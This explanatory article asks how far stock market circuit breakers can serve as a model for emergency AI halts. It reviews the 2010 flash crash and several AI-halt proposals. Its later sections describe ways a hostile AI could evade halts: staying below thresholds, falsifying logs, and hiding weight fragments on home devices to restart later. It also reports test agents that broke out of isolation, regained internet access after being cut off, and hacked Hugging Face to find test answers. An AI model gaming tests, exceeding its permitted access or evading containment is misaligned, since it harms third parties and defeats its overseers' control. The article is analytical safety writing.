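# Stock market circuit breakers as a model for stopping AI in an emergency, and where the comparison fails

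## How a market halt works and what there is to halt in AI

A stock market circuit breaker is a rule, fixed in advance, that automatically stops or slows trading when prices move past a threshold. The name comes from the electrical switch that cuts the current when a circuit overloads. A complete but temporary stop is called a trading halt, and it can apply to one security (a share or similar investment) or to a whole market. US exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988.

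Several researchers and lawmakers want comparable halts for AI. A system, or a whole service, would automatically stop or slow down when some measured sign of trouble passed a threshold, and people would then decide whether to restart it. The idea appeals partly because trading programs and AI systems both act faster than anyone can follow, so a stop that has to wait for a meeting may come too late. Markets also offer a long record of emergency stops. How far that record applies to AI depends on which features of markets make a halt work. The afternoon of 6 May 2010 illustrates most of those features, including some that were missing that day.

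### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On that Thursday, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes, an episode now known as the flash crash. It involved two kinds of market with different regulators. Shares trade on stock exchanges and similar venues, which are regulated by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now, trade on separate markets regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). One futures contract, the E-mini S&P 500, follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Traders who expect the whole market to fall often sell this future first, because they can make one sale instead of selling hundreds of shares separately.

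Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, gave the first official timeline in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010). By 2 p.m. New York time the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had slipped about 1.5 per cent amid worries that included Greece's finances. The decline steepened after 2:30, and at 2:42 the Dow was 3.9 per cent below the previous day's close. By 2:47 it had lost another 573 points and reached its low, down 9.16 per cent.

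Schapiro could not yet name a cause. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which presented the joint findings of the two regulators' staffs on 30 September 2010, traced the steepest part of the fall to one very large sale. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company had started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

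Four days after the May 6 crash, CME Group (2010) wrote in *What Happened on May 6th?* that it saw no sign that trading programs in futures had caused the fall. It suspected the stock venues, whose safeguards did not match one another. CME runs the futures exchange, so it had an interest in where the blame fell.

The futures market had its own safeguard, which took effect at 2:45:28. Many investors leave standing "stop" orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a given level. In a fast fall, one batch of these can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a string of stop orders would carry the E-mini's price beyond a range of six index points, CME's system suspends matching, so traders can enter, change or cancel orders but no trades take place. On 6 May the suspension lasted five seconds. The E-mini reached its low for the day as the pause began and rose afterwards.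 CME Group credited the pause with bringing buyers back. The timing is consistent with that, but one case cannot show where prices would have gone without the pause.

Many shares went on falling. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) could slow trading in a single fast-moving stock by switching it from automatic to manual trading, so that a designated dealer could look for buyers. It did this for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and for the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10. Other venues did not have to slow their trading, and by 2009 NYSE handled only about a quarter of the trading in its own listed stocks, down from 79 per cent in 2005. Orders therefore went elsewhere, possibly to venues with fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble reached its low more than a minute after NYSE had slowed trading in it, and Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54.

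The one-cent trades probably resulted from how the market matches orders. Dealers who did not want to buy but kept a price on display would post a placeholder bid of a penny, assuming that nobody would reach it. As prices fell rapidly, some professional trading firms withdrew from the market. An order to sell at the best available price could then use up the remaining higher bids and be filled at a penny.

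Then the Dow regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, and it closed the day down 3.2 per cent. Individual stocks took about 20 minutes to recover, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*.

The exchanges' rules already allowed them to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. After the close, their officials agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 per cent away from the last one at or before 2:40, so someone who had sold at 55 per cent below that price got no relief. Kiplinger puts the number of cancelled trades at more than 20,000. Schapiro acknowledged that cancellation could hurt traders who had bought during the fall, since they had accepted the risk and then lost the reward. The exchanges had chosen the 60 per cent threshold after the event, and Schapiro wanted rules that everyone could know beforehand. An SEC order in the Federal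 Register (2010) approved changes to the cancellation rules that September. CME cancelled no trades in the futures market, which had paused.

The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered that afternoon. Exchanges had created it after 19 October 1987, when US share prices fell 22.6 per cent in a day. In 2010 its lowest trigger was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, which fell by at most 9.16 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m., when the threshold rose to 20 per cent.

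### The US rules today

The SEC approved trial halts for single stocks in June 2010. On 31 May 2012, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, it approved a new system of price bands for single stocks and revised the market-wide rules. The market-wide rules now use the S&P 500 and have lower thresholds than before. The SEC's guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, lists three levels. Each day, the exchanges convert these levels into index points based on the previous close. The middle column below assumes a close of 6,000.

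| Fall from previous close | Trigger level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 5,580 | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% (Level 2) | 5,220 | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 20% (Level 3) | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day, at whatever hour |

The market did not hit any of these thresholds until March 2020. The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) reconstructs that month. Over the weekend before Monday 9 March, the news about COVID-19 had worsened and oil prices had collapsed. Stock trading opened at 9:30 a.m. At 9:34:13 the S&P 500 fell to 7 per cent below Friday's close, and trading in shares and share options stopped across the country. Exchanges began to reopen exactly 15 minutes later, at 9:49:13, by holding auctions, in which each exchange gathers the waiting orders in a stock and matches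 them at a single price. The index recovered to 5.5 per cent below Friday's close, then fell again and ended the day down 7.6 per cent.

Three more halts followed, on 12, 16 and 18 March. The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening bell, before most stocks in the index had completed their opening auctions.

Price bands work on a smaller scale and far more often. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, or LULD. A data processor averages the prices of a stock's trades over the past five minutes and sets a band around that average. For a large company's stock above $3, the band is normally 5 per cent either way, so a stock averaging $25 may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds. If a buyer takes the offer or the seller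 withdraws it within that time, trading continues. Otherwise, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states, the slower stage that comes before a pause. About one in nine led to a pause, or roughly 43 pauses on an average trading day, so the slower stage is usually enough.

The bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., but trading now extends beyond those hours. Private venues called alternative trading systems have offered overnight trading for about three years. The big exchanges scheduled their own overnight sessions to start late on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). NYSE's session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. with price limits of 20 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). The LULD Plan Operating Committee's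 main work for the year was extending the bands to overnight trading.

### What a market halt relies on

Market halts work only because trades in listed shares must pass through exchanges, or through brokers and private venues that also answer to regulators. Seventeen exchanges take part in the price-band plan, along with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers. Trading venues are a chokepoint, a place an activity must pass through, so whoever controls it can stop the activity. There are many venues, but regulators know them all and can set rules for them.

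The trigger is a single public number, the percentage fall in the S&P 500. Anyone can watch it approach the 7 per cent line, and nobody has to judge on the day whether the situation is serious enough. It also directly measures what the rule exists to limit, a general fall in prices. After March 2020, the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group considered whether the price of a traded product, such as the E-mini, would make a better trigger. It kept the index but asked for a second, independent calculation of it as a backup.

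A halt must also apply to every venue at once. During the flash crash, NYSE slowed trading in Accenture, and sellers found worse prices elsewhere. Schapiro called coverage of all venues for stocks, options and stock-related futures "a vitally important element" of market-wide circuit breakers. That coverage has to be maintained. In March 2020 the overnight limit on E-mini futures was 5 per cent, while the stock market's first trigger was 7 per cent, and CME later moved its limit to match. The firms that carry market data test the halt messages four times a year to make sure each exchange's computers will recognise them.

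Until an order is executed, the seller still has the shares and the buyer still has the money, and either can withdraw before trading resumes. Waiting hurts people who need to trade, but the halt itself leaves everybody's holdings unchanged. Even a completed trade can be reversed for a short time, because shares and money have not yet changed hands and the records of venues and brokers identify the trade. This allowed the exchanges to undo 20,000 trades after the flash crash, though at some cost to the people on the other side of them.

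Finally, prices often return towards their earlier level after a temporary shock, which is called price reversion. On 6 May 2010 this took minutes. A pause suits that kind of fall, because buyers who have stepped away may come back once they have had time to look at the market. It helps less when prices are falling because of bad news, as in March 2020, when a 15-minute halt could not change the course of the pandemic. Economists dispute whether halts calm markets, since traders who see a threshold approaching may rush to sell before it is reached. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, a group of exchanges advised by trading firms, concluded that the March 2020 halts appear to have calmed volatility without causing harm.

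### What there is to halt in AI

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. AI has no single activity that corresponds to trading, so "stopping AI" in an emergency could mean any of five things: ceasing to develop a model, ceasing to run it, blocking people's access to it, disconnecting it from other systems, or shutting down the underlying hardware.

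People often call any means of shutting an AI system down quickly a kill switch, whether it works automatically or on someone's order. A circuit breaker is the automatic kind, with a threshold fixed beforehand, and it may slow a system down instead of stopping it. (AI researchers also use "circuit breaker" for an unrelated technique that alters a model's internal processing so that it refuses harmful requests.)

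Training produces a model's weights. A developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the model, and software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Later stages often have the model attempt tasks and reward it for success, so a model can already be taking actions, usually in test environments, before its release. Stopping a training run is technically simple. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals in case a machine fails, and a halted run can restart from the latest copy. Halting training delays the next model but doesn't affect models already in use.

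Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs or actions. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each takes a new round of calculation, so whoever operates the machine can stop the model mid-sentence. The weights stay on the disk, and stopping one copy does not prevent another from running in another building.

People who use an AI model usually do not own the machine it runs on, so their access can be stopped separately. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT, runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Each request goes through the provider's systems, so the provider can refuse a single request, suspend an account, limit how many requests a customer may send in a minute, or close the model to everyone. Of the places where somebody could stop AI, the provider's systems look most like a stock exchange. A limit on requests works rather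 like a price band, slowing activity without ending it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Meta has published many of its Llama models this way. The publisher can remove the weights from its own website, but it has no account to suspend or server to switch off when somebody runs a copy at home or in a rented data centre. Companies also sell hosted access to open-weight models, but a customer cut off from one of those services can move to another or download the weights.

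An AI agent is a model set up to take actions with software tools over many steps. The model itself only produces outputs. A surrounding program reads them, carries out any instructions they contain, such as running a command or sending an email, and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. To do anything outside its own machine, the agent needs connections such as passwords, access keys, a network link or a payment account. Cutting these stops the agent from acting outside its machine, even if the model keeps running. The agent's operator can cut them, and so can the owner of the system at the other end, as when a bank blocks a card or a company cancels a login. Each block covers only one system and doesn't undo earlier actions, such as emails already sent.

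Every AI system depends on hardware, which includes the chips that do the calculating and the buildings, power and cooling that keep them running. A data centre's operator can shut machines down without knowing which model is on them or what it is doing, and this stops both training and inference on those machines. It also stops the work of every other customer who shares them, which might include handling a hospital's records or a shop's payments. A shutdown is more effective against large models than small ones. Training one of the largest takes thousands of chips working together, which are hard to hide and easy to unplug, while a small open-weight model can run on an ordinary laptop.

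## The case for automatic AI halts modelled on markets

The main argument for automatic AI halts is that a failure at machine speed can do most of its damage before anyone understands it, so people should choose the response beforehand and let a machine carry it out. In an example from trading, a server at the firm Knight Capital began running code on 1 August 2012 for a function that the firm had stopped using years earlier. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) recounts that Knight had only 212 customer orders to fill, but its system sent out over 4 million within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

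In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the flash crash, including the five-second automatic pause in futures trading and the recovery that followed (quoted in Grossi 2016, a blog review also titled *Superintelligence*). Automation had made the fall worse, but it also triggered the pause, which no official could have ordered in time. Bostrom also recommended "tripwires" for advanced AI, which disable a system at once if it does something its makers expect it never to do. One example is a decoy internet connection that shuts the system down if the system tries to use it.

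Having a person approve every action would also prevent a runaway failure, but it would lose the speed that makes automation attractive. An automatic halt lets the system run fast in normal conditions and brings people in only when something looks wrong. This works only if people know in advance which measurements indicate a problem, and if the halt takes effect before the harm is complete.

A permanent delay between an AI agent's decisions and the resulting actions would give AI providers and regulators more time to respond. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that belong to different organisations, proposes making such a delay compulsory in markets. It also proposes circuit breakers that limit or pause activity when many agents start acting alike, and compares them to those of stock markets.

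### A breaker for an economy of AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a fuller design in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of limited agents that divide up work and buy services from one another. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might coordinate, another fetch company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. None of the four could write the report alone, so a developer who tested each agent separately would miss what the group can do.

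They propose making the agents trade inside a "sandbox", a controlled environment that connects to the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure only through channels that overseers monitor. Before entering, each agent would need an unforgeable digital identity tied to a legal owner, and so would any new agents it created.

Inside the sandbox, monitoring software would watch for signs of runaway activity. Tomašev and colleagues suggest three: a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. When one of these crossed its threshold, the system would respond in stages. It might first raise the cost of transactions, or limit how many requests particular agents or one part of the market could make. The last stage would be to pause all non-essential activity throughout the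 sandbox. Stock exchanges use a similar progression for single shares, where most limit states end without a trading pause.

A Level 1 halt in the stock market ends after 15 minutes, whether or not anyone knows why prices fell. In the sandbox, by contrast, a halt would automatically send the problem to analysts, and full operation would resume only after they had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

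The design has separate triggers for sudden gains in ability, such as a jump in success rates on test tasks or an agent producing new agents unusually fast. The system would then quarantine the agents involved and ration their computing power. In an emergency, it could also disable the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

Stopping a group of agents takes more than stopping its members one at a time, because an agent may already have delegated parts of its task to others. The sandbox would therefore have to track all delegated work. Tomašev and colleagues would let automated overseers order some stops themselves, since people may react too slowly.

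They would also hide the details of the monitoring from the agents, so the agents could not learn to stay just below a threshold. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, and some economists expect a rush to sell as prices fall towards one. Secrecy might prevent such a rush, but it would make it harder for outsiders to check that the operator had applied the rule fairly.

The largest difficulty is what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. An economy of agents is useful only if it can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. People could check what passes through, but a capable system might manipulate them or send more than they could read. The researchers want to try the idea on narrow, controllable uses first. They specify what a circuit breaker should measure but set no thresholds, and finding those would probably take such trials.

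### How fast a breaker has to be

Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System writing in a personal capacity, work out mathematically when a circuit breaker can act in time (*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, 2026). They treat the breaker as a problem of control under partial observation, in which a controller must decide when to step in without seeing the system's true condition.

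In the model, a few numbers describe an agent's risk. For a trading agent, one might be its leverage, or how much it trades with borrowed money. Each number has a limit and normally fluctuates around a safe level. At some unknown moment the agent may enter a harmful mode, perhaps because it has read a malicious instruction, and the numbers begin to drift towards their limits. Monitors take imperfect readings at intervals. Once the evidence of drift is strong enough, the controller slows the agent down or returns it to an earlier state.

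The breaker can work only if the time to detect the problem plus the time to react is shorter than the time the agent takes to reach its limit. The average detection time is

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) ÷ I)

where Δ is the interval between readings, α is the tolerated level of false alarms and I is the amount of evidence in each reading. Fewer false alarms mean slower detection.

Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading agent that will breach its leverage limit 20 seconds after it starts to drift. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, α at 0.001 and I at 0.2, detection takes about 3.5 seconds and the reaction another 0.05, well within the 20 seconds available. With a reading every 30 seconds, the same formula puts detection at more than 17 minutes. To keep the average delay under 20 seconds, the readings would have to come at least every 0.57 seconds. Slowing the agent would allow longer gaps between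 readings, which is a good reason to limit its activity before stopping it altogether.

Faster readings do not help if the monitors measure the wrong thing. Suppose they count a coding agent's destructive operations but do not record the targets. The agent could switch from deleting scratch files to deleting the main copy of a program without changing the count. More counters of the same kind would not reveal the switch. An accident would involve such a gap only by chance, but an attacker can look for one.

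Adding monitors also helps less when they share a source of error. If each monitor's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, averaging N monitors leaves a variance of σ²(r + (1 − r)/N). With a correlation of 0.5, five monitors reduce the variance to 60 per cent of a single monitor's, and no number of monitors can reduce it below 50 per cent. For example, five programs that read the same activity log will all miss an attack that falsifies the log.

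A breaker that works can also hide the problem. If it keeps an agent's leverage down, the leverage figure looks normal even while the agent keeps trying to raise it. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend monitoring the agent's attempts, such as the orders it drafts, before any control blocks them.

Their strongest result concerns acts that are instant and irreversible, such as sending a payment. If these occur at random at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one in a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), whatever the monitors do. At an average of one such act per 100 days, the chance over 30 days is about 26 per cent. The only remedy in the model is to remove the agent's ability to perform the act.

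This result depends largely on the model's assumptions that the act takes no time and that the controller cannot affect how often it occurs. In practice, a breaker that had already paused an agent for some other reason would usually stop its next payment too. The result therefore applies best to acts that come without warning. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a breaker regains some power when an act takes time to become final, as a share trade does before settlement. The compulsory delay in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would create that time for AI agents. How much time real agents would need is unknown, because the model uses illustrative numbers and nobody has yet fitted it to a working system.

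### A simulated market with 400 trading agents

Wang and Saxena tested automatic stops on simulated traders that behave like current language models. The setting is plausible, since the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. The researchers first asked three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, what they would do with 300 shares they held in various market conditions. When shown an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company, the OpenAI model sold in 77 per cent of cases and the other two always sold. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the entire holding.

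The researchers then simulated a market in a single share worth $100 and filled it with agents that followed these measured habits. Each agent made a decision every 240 seconds, because a widely used trading program built on language models had taken more than four minutes per decision in their tests. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below $100 and sold whenever it rose above $100. The researchers ran the market for one hour at a time, 50 times for each combination of settings. Each run included one of three shocks: the fake headline, a moderately large sale, or a much larger sale that by itself caused a crash the size of the one in 2010.

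Two of the controls operated outside the language model. A fast stop froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. Hard limits capped each agent's holding and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. The researchers also tried the price bands that US exchanges apply to large companies' shares. The table gives the average deepest percentage fall in price with 400 agents based on the DeepSeek model.

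| Setting | Fake headline | Moderate sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Agents, exchange price bands | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Agents, hard limits only | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Agents, fast stop only | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents, fast stop and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

Without controls, the fake headline caused a fall of at least 5 per cent in every run. The fast stop removed nearly all the damage that the agents added, without using the language model. But making the model faster, so that the agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9 per cent.

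The exchange price bands did badly because they follow the average price of the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the headline never triggered a pause. An unmodified stock market breaker can therefore miss a failure even in a stock market if AI agents cause it at a pace the rule was not designed for.

The action that follows the trigger also mattered. When the researchers replaced the hard limit with a rule that sold an agent's shares after a 3 per cent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past the threshold, a chain reaction that freezing an agent avoids.

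The fast stop also produced false alarms. In an hour without a shock, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Google agents 2.4 times, because the agents' own trades sometimes moved the price sharply. A less sensitive threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and still prevented the crashes.

The simulation favours halts more than a real market would, because some traders always know that the share is worth $100 and buy when it is cheaper. Wang and Saxena addressed part of this by also testing true bad news that cut the share's value by 8 per cent. Uncontrolled agents pushed the price about 10 per cent below its new value, while with both controls it settled within 0.1 per cent of that value. Crashes also depended on timing. When agents made decisions at intervals varying from one to ten minutes, 400 of them caused a crash after the headline in only 13 per cent of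 runs, though 600 did so in 97 per cent.

The main lesson for AI outside trading is that the stop should sit outside the model. Of the 15 published designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed, none describes a halt that works without waiting for the language model. US rules already require brokers to block orders above preset limits, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Other fields have equivalents, such as hospital ordering systems that reject dangerous doses and software platforms that can revoke an agent's access. An AI agent cannot argue its way past a limit of this kind, as it might if the limit were only an instruction in its prompt.

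The researchers did not simulate these other fields, and their comparison suggests that fast stops matter most where harm happens quickly, as in trading and cryptocurrency. In health care, where a wrong entry in a patient's record can look plausible for months, they prioritize checking records against what happened.

### A breaker for military AI

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an army officer and two academics extend the argument to weapons. They worry that AI systems on opposing sides could respond to each other so quickly that a skirmish becomes a war. A human commander on one side may not prevent this. If a system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Polish-Lithuanian border and recommends a response, the commander may have only minutes to decide and little choice but to trust it.

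The proposed circuit breaker would use an "escalation metric" that combines signs such as more combatants, new fronts and more kinds of weapons. Arms treaties would require every country to build the breaker into its military AI. If fighting escalated too quickly, the breaker would pause or reduce offensive action by autonomous weapons and decision systems on all sides. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening while they decided what to do.

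The three authors concede that a stock exchange has central control over trading and that combat has nothing comparable. They also concede that an attacker might advance in steps too small to trigger the breaker, and that the defender could lose ground during a pause. They would accept some tactical defeats to avoid a larger war. A country that expected to be the defender might not accept them, and it would also have to trust that its enemy's breaker worked. The authors suggest that, as a first step, the Pentagon test the idea in simulations.

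### Which features of markets the proposals rely on

All these proposals need a chokepoint where agents' actions can be blocked. Trading agents already have one, because their orders pass through brokers that can refuse them. But each broker controls only its own customers, while the simulation applied the same fast stop to every agent. Tomašev and colleagues would have to create a chokepoint by persuading or requiring agents to work inside the sandbox, which would not cover agents already working on the open internet. In war, a treaty would have to provide the control that an exchange provides in a market.

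The proposals also need a trigger that tracks the harm. Price tracks a market crash well if the rule measures it over the right period. Software can count transactions and new tools in an economy of agents, but nobody has shown what level of either comes before serious harm. An escalation metric would be even harder to establish because opposing armies would have to agree on how to calculate it and then supply honest figures.

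An investor whose agent has been frozen loses little by waiting, because they still own the same shares, although the value of those shares may change. The sandbox design exempts essential activity from a full pause, so someone would have to decide beforehand which agents do work that cannot wait. On a battlefield, the side that is losing ground when the pause begins may be unable to regain it.

Only the trading simulation has anything like price reversion, and the researchers built it in by including traders who buy below $100. The sandbox design does not assume that conditions will improve during a halt, so analysts must deal with the cause before full operation resumes. A military pause would give commanders time to think, but it would not by itself give either side a reason to withdraw.

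## The case against relying on the market model

Critics of the comparison with markets make two arguments. One is that a pause can stop an accident but not an opponent, who can wait it out or find a way around it. The other is that an off switch built into AI systems is itself dangerous, because attackers could take it over and governments could misuse it.

### Accidents and opponents

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases an emergency plan on the difference between accidents and opponents. The plan covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The emergency measures are for the extremely costly cases, because only earlier preparation could have helped in the impossible ones.

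In an accidental loss of control, AI systems cause harm without trying to escape human authority. For example, many agents might compete for electricity, or for the money available in a market, and use it up before anyone can step in. The harm comes from the agents' speed and the links between them, so slowing the agents or cutting the links ends it. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such cases and compares the fastest cases to flash crashes.

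In an adversarial loss of control, a system intends to undermine human control and adapts to people's responses. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps. More senior decision-makers would have to authorise the harsher steps, and each step would stay in place until people had verified that the threat was gone.

The features that make a stock market halt bearable for investors would help a hostile AI system. It could stay just below a public threshold, wait out a 15-minute halt, or copy itself to other machines before the halt began.

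Even among accidents, the argument for breakers holds only for fast ones. Gruetzemacher also classes a gradual loss of control as accidental. In this case, people depend on AI for years and forget how to manage without it. Nothing sudden would trigger a breaker, and disconnecting the systems would not bring back the lost skills.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such safeguard. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that there is no good way to call a time-out in war. He also expects competition to push armies towards faster machines, even ones they distrust, because the slower side fears losing.

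The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published a proposal for a battlefield circuit breaker meant to provide such a time-out. Scharre does not reject the idea. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, lists circuit breakers as vital and a ban on autonomous weapons as unlikely in a summary. Scharre's point is that somebody would have to build for war what exchanges already have.

### Matching the response to the damage

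Gruetzemacher sorts emergency responses into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Scale of disruption | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, sealed test environments, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
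| 1 | Networks or groups of data centres | Shutdown orders from regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency control of computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, joint action by several countries |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure over a wide area | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

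The threshold for each class depends on the damage the response would do. If closing a region's data centres would cost about $1 billion, officials should do it only when the incident threatens at least roughly that much harm. Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries between the classes are blurred.

The plan generally avoids automatic triggers at Class 2, even for accidents. A shutdown on that scale would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so a false alarm would be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher wants very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level before a shutdown.

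A Cold War false alarm shows why. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new missile warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm, according to Scharre's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (CNAS, 2021). Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, but an automatic response would have taken the small number of missiles into account only if its designers had thought to include that check.

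Gruetzemacher allows one exception. If an AI system had already left people unable to carry out a shutdown, a breaker with an extreme threshold might have to do it for them. But a system powerful enough to prevent a human shutdown might also be able to falsify the readings the breaker relied on.

### Stopping a threat and removing it

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone has removed its cause. Gruetzemacher treats removal as a separate stage, because the incident resumes if containment is lifted while the cause remains. Stock exchanges have no removal stage and reopen on schedule.

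Removing the cause of an accident may be as simple as closing the channel agents were using to coordinate. Even then, Gruetzemacher would restart the systems in a "safe mode" with limited functions while engineers checked them. Scharre's paper describes a military accident that such a check might have prevented. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British aircraft, and US forces then kept the Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Nine days later, probably because of electromagnetic interference, one battery detected a missile that did not exist. The standby order had not changed the battery's setting to fire automatically, and the operator, who had forgotten this or never realised it, brought the battery to "ready". It launched at once and shot down a US Navy jet.

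An adversary might prepare for containment. In one of Gruetzemacher's hypothetical cases, an AI system hides pieces of its weights on thousands of home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the news reports that the authorities are lifting their precautions, the program reassembles and restarts the system. The system would run very slowly on such a network, but it would have information about what went wrong the first time.

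One proposed remedy is a "hunter/killer" AI that searches networks for the hostile system and deletes it. Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need as much freedom as its target, which would give people a second powerful system to control. The surest method would be to leave the affected networks and computers disconnected and replace them. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept the cost unless the incident had come close to threatening human survival.

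### An accident that behaved like an opponent

An incident in July 2026 does not fit neatly into either category. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training and testing models on isolated virtual computers. The agents on these computers were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many of them could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They began using the server to leave messages for one another, and they also found ways to reach the internet through it.

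On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. OpenAI's security team blocked one of the routes the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test.

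Nobody had told the agents to do this. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said that no human was in the loop and that the harm was unintended but real. The agents were trying to pass their test, which had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded some similar kinds of cheating, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

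Yet the agents responded to obstacles much as an opponent would. They divided the work, shared stolen passwords and replaced the channel they had lost. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

Gruetzemacher's definition of an adversary depends on intent, which makes it unclear whether these agents qualify. They deliberately got around controls, but apparently to score well rather than to free themselves from human authority. Their reaction to being cut off is easier to interpret. Losing the server interrupted their coordination, as a breaker would have, but they were coordinating again within days because the cause was still there. If activity comes back by a new route after a cut-off, responders should treat it as adversarial, whatever started it.

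*AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues for a legal requirement to build kill switches. It describes three cases since April, found when Anthropic reviewed its own tests, in which the company's Claude models reached the internet through an open path and gained unauthorised access to outside companies. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Closing an open path is much simpler than stopping agents that search for new ones, although the victims of both kinds of incident were other companies.

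### Telling the difference in the first hour

Gruetzemacher does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary during an incident, and acknowledges this as an important gap. After the server outage, OpenAI took 16 days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had already seen an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand what this meant.

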